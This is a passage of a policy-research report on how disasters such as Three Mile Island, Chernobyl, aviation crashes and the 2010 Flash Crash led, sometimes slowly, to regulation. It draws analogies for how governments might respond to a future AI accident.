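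But 60% came after Three Mile Island, and costs and accidents are hard to separate as causes. Stricter controls after the accident and local resistance made plants already under construction slower and more expensive to build. Some of what looks like an economic cause after 1979 was therefore an effect of the accident. Csereklyei also found no significant effect of interest rates or inflation on construction, though few countries had long enough records for a proper test. Csereklyei repeats earlier writers' view that inflation and high interest rates started the decline in nuclear construction and the accident completed it. This view fits the American evidence best.

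The largest consequence of Three Mile Island came from utilities, which cancelled their own orders and then started no new reactor for about thirty years. No federal law banned new reactors, and the House would not accept even a six-month pause. This matters to a forecaster because the utilities' decisions were not a binding response.

After Three Mile Island, the Swedish government called a referendum, which led to a commitment to phase out nuclear power by 2010. Csereklyei cites research by Daniel Nohrstedt, who concluded that there would have been no referendum without the accident, but that the parties acted largely on short-term political interests. The government then let companies fuel new plants and build more, and about two-thirds of the plants were still running at the end of 2010. The chapter on Sweden in *Pathways into and out of Nuclear Power in Western Europe*, a history introduced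 by Kirchhof, is titled "The Referendum that Preserved Nuclear Power".

### Who used Chernobyl

Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, offer an explanation for the steeper decline in democracies after Chernobyl. Nuclear power competes with coal, oil and gas, and the accident gave those industries an argument against it. In the United States, fossil-fuel companies gave more to congressional campaigns after 1986. After the accident, but not before it, members who received more of this money were more likely to vote against nuclear power. Newspapers that carried more fossil-fuel advertising also began to print more anti-nuclear articles.

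After Chernobyl, British members of Parliament officially sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear energy, even compared with other Labour members. They did not speak more about other public safety issues, which suggests that general concern about safety was not the reason.

The study is preliminary, and donations may follow a politician's views as well as shape them. But its findings fit Birkland's account, in which events affect policy through the groups that organise around them. They are also a reason to ask who would gain from restrictions on AI after an accident, since a rival industry may support them more effectively than people worried about the danger.

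Makarin and colleagues also question whether the halt made nuclear power safer. With few new plants to meet demand, democracies kept old reactors running past their planned retirement dates, and incident reports show that such reactors have more accidents.

### Two treaties after Chernobyl and an action plan after Fukushima

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not tell its neighbours, and the outside world learned of it two days later because workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation. Fallout reached much of Europe. By the end of September, governments had adopted two binding conventions through the UN-linked International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The first requires countries to give early notice of a nuclear accident that could affect other countries, and the second covers assistance after an accident.

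Five months is very fast for a treaty, but the conventions were narrow. They dealt with the Soviet silence and with help after an accident, and set no standards for how countries design or run reactors. The governments' legally binding response therefore mostly addressed how the Soviet Union had handled the disaster, not what had caused it. Operators separately founded a world association modelled on INPO, and it too relied on voluntary inspections.

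In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Fukushima and Chernobyl are the only accidents with the highest rating on the international scale, although Fukushima released only between an eighth and a third as much radioactive material as Chernobyl. This time the IAEA's members adopted only a non-binding action plan. One likely reason is that most of the harm fell within Japan. Another is that countries already had a duty to notify their neighbours, the lack of which had been the most obvious gap in 1986.

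After Fukushima, some governments cut back on nuclear power while others kept or expanded it. Germany shut its older reactors immediately and passed a law to close the rest by 2022. Japan halted its plans for new reactors. In France, 57% of people polled in the following months wanted to end the country's reliance on nuclear power, according to PBS's *Did Fukushima Quash the Global “Nuclear Renaissance”?*, but the government kept it. China paused its nuclear expansion and then sped it up, and by 2019 it was producing four times as much nuclear energy as in 2011, according to The Economist's *Nuclear power must be well regulated, not ditched*.

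Germany's reversal looks less sudden over a longer period. The country had decided on a phase-out in 2000, and the government had only recently weakened that decision by letting reactors run longer. Germany also had a strong anti-nuclear movement with a party in parliament. In Kingdon's terms, the proposal was ready and had organised supporters when the accident happened.

### Conditions for an international agreement

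A comparison of historical crises written for people in AI governance uses Chernobyl as its main example of a warning shot that produced treaties. It proposes five conditions that make an international agreement more likely:

- an existing institution has the expertise and standing to bring countries together and draft a text;
- the cause of the event is clear;
- the harm crosses borders;
- the main governments have political reasons to cooperate;
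- a workable solution is available.

Chernobyl met all five conditions. The IAEA already employed nuclear experts and treaty lawyers, and the Soviet Union was a member, so nobody had to create a forum that both sides of the Cold War would accept. Investigators could trace the fallout to one reactor. The Soviet government was under pressure from its neighbours and had begun a policy of greater openness. A duty to notify other countries of an accident was also simple to draft. Three Mile Island did no harm outside the United States and exposed problems that Americans could fix alone. The IAEA responded by offering safety reviews that countries could request, but no treaty followed.

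The comparison selects cases that were well documented, had clear boundaries, came up often in debates about AI and differed in how much cooperation followed. The four main ones are Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone treaty and COVID-19. Including failures reduces selection on the outcome, but four cases cannot show which of the five conditions matter, and the conditions come from the same cases used to illustrate them. The paper describes its result as a rough map rather than a predictive model.

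COVID-19 met some of these conditions but not others. The harm was worldwide, and the World Health Organization (WHO) already existed. But governments disputed whether the virus had come from animals or a laboratory, the United States and China distrusted each other, and rich countries bought vaccines for their own people first. WHO members agreed to negotiate a treaty in December 2021, almost two years after the first reports from China, and adopted the Pandemic Agreement in 2025. It came more than five years after the pandemic began and is weaker than the conventions adopted five months after Chernobyl. The text is meant to be legally binding, but it gives the WHO no direct power to enforce it, and countries adopted it without settling how they would share samples of dangerous pathogens. The United States did not join.

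## Aviation crashes under a permanent investigator

Serious nuclear accidents are too rare to calculate a reliable response rate. Aircraft crash more often, and in the United States a permanent agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates every civil aviation accident, recommends changes and records what became of each recommendation. Accidents should therefore lead to safety rules at least as reliably in aviation as in any other field.

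### Why aviation is a favourable case

In one week of July 1996, 842 people died on American roads, and the national media covered none of those accidents. TWA flight 800 exploded off New York that same week, killing 230 people, and became the year's top press story. The political scientists Roger Cobb and David Primo begin *Plane Crashes and Public Policy*, the first chapter of a 2003 book, with this comparison. Days after the explosion, 83% of regular flyers told pollsters that airlines and government should spend more on safety even if tickets cost more.

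Cobb and Primo quote the sociologist Charles Perrow, who thought the aviation industry "uniquely favored to support safety efforts". Airlines' profits depend on safety. The victims of a crash are known at once and can include members of Congress. A strong union resists attempts to blame the crew and looks for faults in the aircraft or the management. Aircraft repeat the same cycle of take-off, cruise and landing, so engineers quickly learn what fails. Staff also report lesser incidents voluntarily.

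The financial incentive is weaker than it seems, because a single crash often has a negligible effect on an airline's profits. After a ValuJet plane crashed in Florida in 1996, the shares of all low-cost airlines fell sharply while those of the major carriers rose slightly. A crash seems to hurt airlines that passengers consider similar to the one involved, and it may help the others.

### From investigation to rule

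The process has five steps:

1. Investigators examine the wreckage, recordings and records, which takes from several months to several years.
2. The NTSB determines the probable cause.
3. It sends recommendations to whoever can act on them. In aviation that is usually the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but it can be a manufacturer, an airline or a union. Urgent recommendations can go out before the investigation ends.
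4. The recipient replies, and the NTSB classifies the reply as acceptable or unacceptable.
5. If the FAA agrees to make a new rule, it publishes a draft, takes comments and issues a final version.

The NTSB cannot order anyone to act. Unlike the FAA, it can ignore cost. Randy Babbitt, a former head of the FAA, told Featherston, Sterman and colleagues in *Up in the Air* that the agency must send any rule it proposes to the White House budget office with a cost-benefit analysis. The reporters found such analysis mentioned in at least 29 of the exchanges in which the NTSB had judged the FAA's response unacceptable.

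The FAA can act quickly when a remedy is cheap and narrow. In 2018 the NTSB urgently asked it to ban open-door passenger flights that used harnesses people could not release quickly, and the FAA issued the ban three days later. The FAA has been slower to act on a 2016 recommendation to require flight data recorders on charter and other small commercial aircraft. The NTSB has repeated that recommendation five times, and Featherston and colleagues count at least 19 deaths in the accidents that prompted the repetitions.

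### How often recipients adopt recommendations

The NTSB has long reported that recipients adopt about four-fifths of its recommendations. Its *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives 80.5% for 1988 and 82.2% for 2008. The rate barely moved in between, which suggests the figures are cumulative rather than annual.

According to its *2024 Annual Report to Congress*, the NTSB counts a response as "acceptable" if the recipient did what the NTSB asked, did something else that the NTSB considers adequate, or did more than it asked. None of these has to involve a regulation. For example, the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page describes three recommendations from a seaplane crash that killed ten people, which the NTSB closed in April 2026 because the manufacturer had revised its maintenance manual and sent a notice to operators. Unlike a response rate, an adoption rate counts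 recommendations instead of accidents, and it includes many changes that are not binding responses.

The rate also depends on which recommendations are counted in the denominator. In *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations*, Roggow (2025) followed the 187 aviation recommendations that the NTSB issued from 2015 to 2019. By the end of January 2025, the NTSB had closed 80 as acceptable, 29 as unacceptable and nine for other reasons, and 69 were still open. The table compares these results with the figures for all forms of transport in the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*.

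| Recommendations | Closed as acceptable | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All transport, closed in 2025 as acceptable or unacceptable | 113 of 125 | 90% | NTSB |
| The part of these addressed to the FAA | 9 of 15 | 60% | NTSB |
| Aviation, issued 2015–2019, closed as acceptable or unacceptable by January 2025 | 80 of 109 | 73% | Roggow |
| Aviation, issued 2015–2019, including those still open | 80 of 187 | 43% | Roggow |

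The 2025 totals are uncertain, since the NTSB's website instead lists 67 acceptable and 9 unacceptable closures for that year. The FAA's 2025 share is based on only 15 cases, but it was also below the overall rate in 2024, at 18 of 26. A forecaster estimating how often a regulator does what an expert investigator asks should start nearer to 70% than to 90%, and lower still for action within five years.

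Adoption is slow. Roggow found that closed NTSB recommendations had taken a median of 1,463 days, or four years, from issue to closure. Including the 69 open recommendations would raise the median, because all of them were more than five years old.

### Grand Canyon, 1956

On 30 June 1956 a TWA Constellation and a United Airlines DC-7 collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Both were flying outside controlled airspace, where pilots had to watch for other aircraft and avoid them. A controller in Salt Lake City had reports that both planes were at 21,000 feet and expected to cross the same line on the map at 10:31, but the rules did not require a warning.

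The Civil Aeronautics Board, which investigated crashes before the NTSB existed, found that the pilots had not seen each other in time. The FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7*, a history of the accident, notes that the board's report contained no recommendations. The proposals came from planning that began before the crash. A 1955 study had called the need for better air traffic management critical, and in February 1956 President Eisenhower appointed Edward Curtis to draw up a plan.

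Curtis proposed an independent aviation agency in May 1957, and Eisenhower signed a law to modernise air traffic control that August. Congress did not create the agency until after two more collisions, both between civil and military aircraft, in the spring of 1958. Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act on 23 August 1958, and the new agency opened on 31 December, according to the FAA's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*.

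The Act came almost 26 months after the Grand Canyon collision, so a count of reforms within two years would exclude it but include the 1957 law. It came only a few months after the 1958 collisions. The share of collisions followed by reform depends even more on which collisions are counted. The United States had 80 mid-air collisions from 1950 to 1955, none of them between two large airliners, and they had not led to a comparable reform.

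### Colgan Air, 2009

A Colgan Air turboprop crashed near Buffalo, New York, on 12 February 2009, killing everyone on board and one person on the ground. The crew had let the plane slow down too much and then reacted wrongly to the stall warning. On 1 August 2010, less than 18 months later, President Obama signed a law that required co-pilots on airliners to hold the same certificate as captains, which normally takes 1,500 hours of flying. The previous minimum was 250 hours.

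Both Colgan pilots had already flown more than 1,500 hours. AIN (2013), an aviation news service, reports 3,379 hours for the captain and 2,244 for the first officer.

The law required the FAA to propose a rule by January 2011 and finish it by August 2012. The FAA published its proposal in February 2012 and the final rule on 15 July 2013, almost a year late. Congress had allowed for delay by making the certificate requirement take effect on 2 August 2013 whether or not the FAA had written a rule. Legislators who expect an agency to be slow can write the same kind of automatic deadline into other laws.

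In *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013), the FAA estimated that the certificate requirement would cost $6.4 billion, before savings of $2.3 billion from letting some pilots count academic training towards their hours. It listed the benefits as "No Identifiable Accident Benefits". The FAA also added training on its own initiative, which it estimated would cost $313 million and bring benefits of $577 million. To design that training, officials reviewed a decade of crashes and identified 58 that the new standards could have prevented.

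A separate rule on stall training, which addressed the Colgan crew's mistake, followed in November 2013. It gave airlines five years to comply, so they did not have to meet it until ten years after the crash.

### Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–2020

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. The plane was a Boeing 737 MAX, a new version of an old design. Its software included a system called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor, which was giving false readings. Boeing had not described the system in the pilots' manual.

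Nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that made airlines add instructions for pilots to the manual. Strictly speaking, this was a binding response, but it did not change the software or ground the fleet.

Maintenance or the pilots could still have been at fault, since mechanics had replaced the sensor shortly before the crash and another crew had landed safely after meeting the same problem on the previous flight. Indonesian investigators published their final report a year later, and it listed nine contributing factors. But uncertainty about the cause does not fully explain the delay. In December 2018 an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not correct the software. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction. As long as people could blame one airline or one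 crew, new instructions for pilots looked like a reasonable temporary measure.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the MAX the next day and European authorities the day after that. On 12 March the FAA still saw no basis for a grounding, but on 13 March it ordered one, citing satellite data and wreckage that linked the two flights. The American grounding came 135 days after the first crash and three days after the second. Investigators had not finished their work on either crash, but two nearly new planes of the same type had gone down in a similar way, which made it hard to believe that the cause was an isolated failure at one airline.

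The grounding lasted 20 months. On 27 December 2020 President Trump signed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act as part of a large spending bill. The Act made manufacturers disclose more to the FAA about systems like MCAS and tightened supervision of the company employees who certify aircraft on the agency's behalf. As with the 1958 Act, the law came almost 26 months after the first crash, and it falls within a two-year limit only if counted from a later crash.

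### Aviation security before and after September 2001

Attacks on aircraft led to many recommendations but little change for more than a decade. After a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Scotland in December 1988, a presidential commission called the American security system "seriously flawed". *Airline Insecurity* (Yeoman, 2002) lists some of the dozens of proposals the commission made in 1990, including better training for passenger screeners and a way to stop people checking in a suitcase and then not boarding.

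The next large push followed the crash of TWA flight 800, because many people at first suspected a bomb. Congress funded more explosive-detection machines in the autumn of 1996, but the NTSB later concluded that a fuel tank had exploded. Governments can therefore act on the wrong danger while the cause of a disaster is uncertain, provided that a proposal to address that danger already exists.

Two months after the September 2001 attacks, Congress required the government to screen all checked luggage for explosives by the end of 2002. Government Executive's *It Takes a Tragedy* (2003) points out that this came 13 years after the bombing of Pan Am 103. The September 2001 hijackers had not used bombs in luggage. Birkland counted luggage screening among the older ideas in the response to the attacks, although he saw some real innovation in cockpit security. His 2006 book *Lessons of Disaster*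 also treats implementation separately from policy change. The gap between the two was wide in aviation security, since experts had identified weaknesses in screening long before 2001 and these had not been fixed.

Size may matter more for attacks on aviation than Birkland found it did for natural disasters and industrial accidents. *Policy change in aviation security, Canada and the United States, 1985-2005*, a 2007 thesis, lists the size of an attack, its target, the attackers and the ingenuity of the method as the four factors that most affect how much risk the public perceives.

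### Do rules written after crashes only fit the last crash?

Cobb and Primo think crashes can mislead policymakers. Airliners crash so rarely that a single accident may be nearly random and reveal little about the safety of the whole system. The search for one clear cause can draw money and attention away from measures that would save more lives. The 1,500-hour requirement supports their argument, since both Colgan pilots had more than 1,500 hours when they crashed.

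Flying has nevertheless become far safer. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and a colleague calculated in 2024 that commercial aviation worldwide had one passenger death for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–2022. A rule that fits only the last crash can still help if that kind of crash would otherwise recur, and after several decades such rules cover most of the common causes. Roggow cites the device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground, which airlines installed after NTSB recommendations.

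We can't tell from Barnett's figures how much of the improvement came from regulation, because engines, radar and flight simulators also improved. The Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) warns that the effect of rules meant to prevent rare catastrophes is inherently hard to measure. Known dangers also persist despite the improvement. After an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, the NTSB issued 50 recommendations and complained six months later that many serious gaps remained.

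### Which of these conditions hold for AI

AI accidents will sometimes be as visible as plane crashes. When a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, the police knew within minutes, and the NTSB investigated because it also covers road vehicles. But an AI system that corrupts a company's records or helps someone break into a network leaves no wreckage, and the affected company may be the only one that knows.

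The causes of AI accidents will usually be harder to establish. Developers can record what a model received and produced, much as a flight recorder does, but the record does not show why the model behaved as it did. MCAS was a short piece of conventional software with a written specification, and people still disagreed for months about how much it was to blame. The United States also has no permanent body required to investigate every serious accident involving a general-purpose AI model.

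AI companies need public confidence, but that confidence is less closely tied to safety than it is in aviation. Airline passengers bear the risk of a crash themselves and can choose another airline, whereas an AI system can harm people who never used it.

Every copy of an AI model has the same flaws, as every 737 MAX did, so one well-understood accident is evidence about all of them. A regulator with the right powers could order the developer to withdraw the model everywhere at once, though this would not work for a model whose files anyone can download. Aircraft designs stay in service for decades, but AI companies replace their models within months. If a slower remedy aimed at one model took four years, the median for NTSB recommendations, the developer would have retired the model long before.

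## The 2010 Flash Crash and other automated trading failures

On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and largely recovered in little more than half an hour, mostly through orders that computers placed without a person approving each one. The crash is the closest historical parallel to an AI accident in which several software systems interact and cause sudden public harm. As in aviation, regulators with broad powers were already in place. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the stock market. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now.

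### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The two agencies issued their joint findings on 30 September 2010, almost five months after the crash, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the joint report's account at length. The trouble started in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. All times are Eastern.

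- **2:32 p.m.** Prices were already falling because of worries about European government debt. A mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion.
- **2:41.** High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, had bought some of these contracts and now began to sell them. The E-mini fell by more than 5% in under five minutes.
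- **2:45:13.** In the next 14 seconds these firms traded over 27,000 contracts, many of them with one another, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.
- **2:45:28.** Offers to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the level that morning. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds.
- **2:45:33.** Trading resumed, and the E-mini soon began to recover.
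- **By 3:00.** Many individual shares had kept falling. Since 2:40, investors had made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from where they had stood at 2:40. Some shares changed hands for a penny and others for $100,000.
- **3:08.** The E-mini was almost back to its earlier price.

InvestmentNews' *SEC approves halts for S&P 500 stocks after 10% swings* puts the loss in share values at $862 billion in 20 minutes. Shares regained most of that value the same afternoon, and the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades. The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell by almost 1,000 points at its lowest and closed down 347, according to the Los Angeles Times (2010).

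### The dispute over the cause

The joint report began its account with the large seller, which officials later confirmed was the fund company Waddell & Reed. Its program sold contracts at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. When high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth, volume rose, so the program sold faster into a falling market. It finished in about 20 minutes, though the firm had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* points out that the firm could have sold the contracts in a single block or had a person manage the sale.

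Nanex, a market data company, disputed this account. It argued that the seller never submitted orders that would execute immediately, and so had waited for buyers instead of pushing the price down. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a later study by Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, which found that half of the seller's orders were market orders, orders to sell at once at the best available price.

Other people blamed high-frequency traders. Kirilenko and colleagues tested this with records of every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before it. They compared how much these firms bought or sold each second with how the price moved, and found that the relationship did not change during the crash. Together with slower market makers, the high-frequency traders never held more than about 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

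This is good evidence that the firms' programs did not malfunction, but their normal behaviour may still have made the fall worse. On ordinary days too, they tended to take the last orders available at a price just before the price moved. The joint report drew on an early version of the study, so the study is not independent confirmation of the report.

In April 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with spoofing. A spoofer places large orders and cancels them before anyone can accept, so that other traders misjudge supply or demand. The CFTC alleged that Sarao's program had kept sell orders worth $170 million to $200 million in the E-mini market for more than two hours on the day of the crash. But he switched it off at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used similar methods on many days when no crash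 followed. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, but his plea did not settle what caused the crash. His orders probably added to the selling pressure in a market already short of buyers, though less than the large sale did.

### Trading pauses and price bands

The SEC approved the first new safeguard on 10 June 2010, nearly four months before the joint report and long before anyone had settled these arguments. A rule that stops trading after a sudden fall works in much the same way whatever caused the fall, so regulators could adopt it without a full explanation of the crash.

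| Measure | Adopted | In operation | Time from crash to operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses in single stocks | 10 June 2010 | June 2010 | 5 weeks |
| Market access rule | 3 November 2010 | July 2011 | 14 months |
| Price bands and revised market-wide pauses | 31 May 2012 | April 2013 | 35 months |
| Consolidated audit trail | 11 July 2012 | July 2024 | 14 years |

The June rule created circuit breakers for individual stocks. If a share in the S&P 500 moved by 10% within five minutes, every exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes. The SEC (2010) noted that the older circuit breakers, which halt the whole market, had not triggered on 6 May. They required a 10% fall in the Dow, and it had fallen about 9%. In September the SEC extended the new circuit breakers to the 1,000 largest companies and some funds, and approved clearer rules for cancelling erroneous trades.

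These pauses began only after a share had traded at a bad price, whereas the price bands approved in 2012 block such trades. Retirement Income Journal's *The SEC Approves New Circuit Breakers to Control Market Volatility* describes bands set around a share's average price over the previous five minutes, 5% either side for the most traded securities and 10% for others. Trading pauses if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. The SEC also lowered the first threshold for halting the whole market to a 7% fall in the S&P 500. Both measures were due to start on 4 February 2013, according to Davis Polk's *SEC Approves “Limit Up-Limit Down” Plan and Tighter Circuit Breakers* (2012), but they began that April.

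The bands had their first severe test on 24 August 2015, when fears about the Chinese economy made the Dow fall by more than 1,000 points in early trading. The bands triggered 1,278 trading halts in 471 securities. Most of the halts were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. The Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* lists that morning and the Flash Crash among the events that made regulators worry about aggressive automated strategies.

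Dealers price a fund by adding up the prices of the shares it holds, which is hard when trading in some of those shares has been halted. Dealers therefore withdrew or offered very low prices, which caused more halts. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly fell by about a quarter while the index was down about 5%. The market-wide breakers did not trigger because the index never reached the 7% threshold.

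The price bands limited how far each trade could stray from recent prices, but they also spread the disruption between securities that depend on one another. In 2017, the exchanges changed how shares reopen after a halt. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread in the United States, the market-wide circuit breakers stopped trading on four days.

### The audit trail

In 2010 nobody could look up every order in the American stock market. Each exchange kept its own records in its own format, and regulators had to request and merge them. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes this process as slow and prone to error. E-mini futures contracts trade on one exchange, so the CFTC had records that identified each account, and researchers could use them to study the futures market in detail.

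Gensler (2023), then the SEC's chair, recalled that the agency proposed a single database three weeks after the crash. It would give each order an identifier and link every later step, from routing to sale or cancellation. The proposal would have required firms to report in real time, but the final rule, adopted in July 2012, gave them until the next morning. JD Supra's *SEC Adopts Rule to Require Consolidated Audit Trail for Markets* reports that two of the five commissioners opposed the rule because it did not go far enough.

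The rule required the exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, to design a database together. The SEC (2012) gave them 270 days to submit a plan. Once it approved the plan, exchanges would have one year to start reporting, most brokers two and some small brokers three. The SEC did not approve a plan until November 2016. Under the rule's deadlines, the last brokers would then have started reporting by late 2019, but the exchanges did not report the system complete until July 2024.

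It also cost much more than expected. In 2016 the SEC estimated running costs of about $55.8 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. The 2016 plan had allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system took in 154 trillion in 2024. The SEC has let the exchanges remove names, addresses and social security numbers to protect privacy, so regulators still rely on older systems for some information about customers.

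The audit trail was still running in December 2026, but its future form was undecided. In 2025 a federal appeals court had struck down the arrangement for sharing its costs. In March 2026 the SEC cut how long the system keeps data and how much processing it does, according to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026). On 20 November the SEC proposed rescinding Rule 613, which created the trail, according to Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026).

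The SEC would take over the audit trail from 29 exchanges and associations. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) says that firms would keep reporting substantially the same data and that comments are due by 25 January 2027. SIFMA (2026), the main trade association for brokers and investment banks, supports the change. Regulators would keep the data, so it would be misleading to call the proposal a rollback because of the word "rescind". But the audit trail would then depend on Congress to fund it every year.

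### Knight Capital and control of the software

The market access rule of November 2010 came closest to regulating the trading programs themselves. Some brokers had let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, without any checks. The SEC (2010) required brokers to automatically block orders that exceed a credit limit or look like mistakes.

WilmerHale's *A Return to Modesty* (2010) dates the SEC's published proposal for this rule to 26 January 2010, more than three months before the Flash Crash, and the SEC's announcement of the final rule did not mention the events of 6 May. Many accounts still list the rule among the reforms that followed the crash. The crash may have helped it pass, but the SEC would quite possibly have adopted it anyway.

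The rule was in force when Knight Capital, one of the largest American stock traders, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. A technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. A setting in the new program switched on an old, unused function on that server, which kept sending orders because it no longer registered when customers' orders had been filled. From 212 customer orders, Knight's system made over four million trades in 154 stocks. Staff then removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which made the problem worse. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent employees 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them.

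The exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, so Knight bore most of the loss, and a competitor acquired the firm the following year. In 2013 the SEC fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls, in its first case under the market access rule. The rule was already in force when the loss occurred, but Knight had not installed a check that would have stopped the orders.

In November 2014 the SEC adopted Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity, which requires exchanges, clearing houses and large trading platforms to test their systems, keep backups and report serious failures. Knight's loss was one of several incidents that prompted the rule, along with a three-hour halt at the Nasdaq exchange in 2013. The rule did not cover brokers' own order systems, the kind that had failed at Knight. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

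The CFTC tried to regulate trading programs more directly. Its 2015 proposal, Regulation Automated Trading, would have made more trading firms register, test their algorithms and install risk controls. Firms would also have had to keep their source code available for officials to inspect without a subpoena. Trading firms objected strongly that this would expose their most valuable secrets. The CFTC softened the provision in 2016 but withdrew the whole proposal in June 2020. That December it instead adopted general principles that require futures exchanges to prevent and limit disruptions from electronic trading. Meanwhile, the use of AI in futures and related markets has "ballooned", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Derivatives and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission*.

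The European Union did impose direct duties on firms that use trading algorithms, through MiFID II, a directive it adopted in 2014 and applied from January 2018. Firms must test their algorithms before using them, tell regulators that they use them, and be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Regulators can demand details of a firm's strategies. These rules took effect more than seven and a half years after the Flash Crash, as part of a wider revision of European market law.

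The EU's trading rules, which Britain kept after leaving, have not prevented every serious error. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. An algorithm sold $1.4 billion of the rest before the trader cancelled the order, and these sales caused a brief fall in several European markets.

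### Existing powers and the exchanges' interests

Congress passed no law specifically in response to the Flash Crash. The Senate Banking Committee held a hearing two weeks later, and the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, mainly a response to the 2008 financial crisis, included an explicit ban on spoofing. The SEC's measures relied on powers it already had, so it could write binding rules without waiting for legislators, as regulators did after Three Mile Island.

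The exchanges and FINRA, not the SEC, wrote the rules for the first circuit breakers. After the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, called in the heads of the exchanges, the exchanges and FINRA proposed the pauses on 18 May (a date reported by HousingWire), and the SEC approved them 23 days later. The exchanges had good reasons to cooperate. Pauses cost them little and reassured investors, but an exchange that paused alone would have sent its customers to competitors, so each needed a rule that applied to all of them. SIFMA said in 2012 that it had strongly supported both the single-stock limits and the revised market-wide breakers since 2010.

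Legal powers alone cannot explain why the other measures went so differently. The SEC had enough authority to order the audit trail in 2012, yet the trail took 12 more years to complete. The exchanges had to build and pay for a system that would mainly be used by their regulators, and they argued with brokers over the cost. The trail was also technically much harder to build than a five-minute trading pause, so it is unclear how much of the delay came from reluctance. The CFTC's proposal needed no complex shared database, but it threatened trading firms' secrets, and it failed.

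If governments responded to an AI accident in the same way, they would quickly adopt shutdown procedures that the large developers were willing to accept, but take years to get reliable information about how the systems behave. Even these procedures would be harder to apply to AI than to share trading. Every share trade passes through an exchange or another regulated firm that can refuse it, and the exchanges were able to cancel the worst trades of 6 May. A downloadable AI model has no such checkpoint, and nobody can undo the release of dangerous information once others have copied it.

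## How long it takes from disaster to law to compliance

After the Flash Crash, American regulators had trading pauses running within five weeks, but the audit trail took 14 years. How long a response takes therefore depends on which part of it a researcher measures. A legislature passes a law, an agency usually turns it into detailed rules, and companies then change what they build or do. The time it takes to pass the law is the enactment lag. The time the other two stages take is the compliance lag, which is often much longer.

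President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act on 21 July 2010, 22 months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. One section of the act, known as the Volcker rule, limits banks' trading for their own profit. Five agencies had to agree on the details and finished in December 2013. Banks had until July 2015, almost seven years after Lehman's failure, to comply with most of the rule.

### Twelve disasters and the laws that followed

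The table lists twelve disasters that people often credit with prompting a new law, along with the law most closely associated with each. That law was not always the first binding response.

| Disaster | Date | Law | Date of law | Months | Bill already existed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinking of the Titanic | 15 Apr 1912 | Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea | 20 Jan 1914 | 21 | No |
| Elixir Sulfanilamide | 11 Oct 1937 | US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | 25 Jun 1938 | 8 | Yes |
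| Thalidomide | Nov 1961 | US drug amendments | 10 Oct 1962 | 11 | Yes |
| Seveso chemical release, Italy | 10 Jul 1976 | First Seveso directive | 24 Jun 1982 | 71 | No |
| Bhopal gas leak, India | 3 Dec 1984 | US right-to-know law | 17 Oct 1986 | 22 | In part |
| Exxon Valdez oil spill | 24 Mar 1989 | US Oil Pollution Act | 18 Aug 1990 | 17 | Yes |
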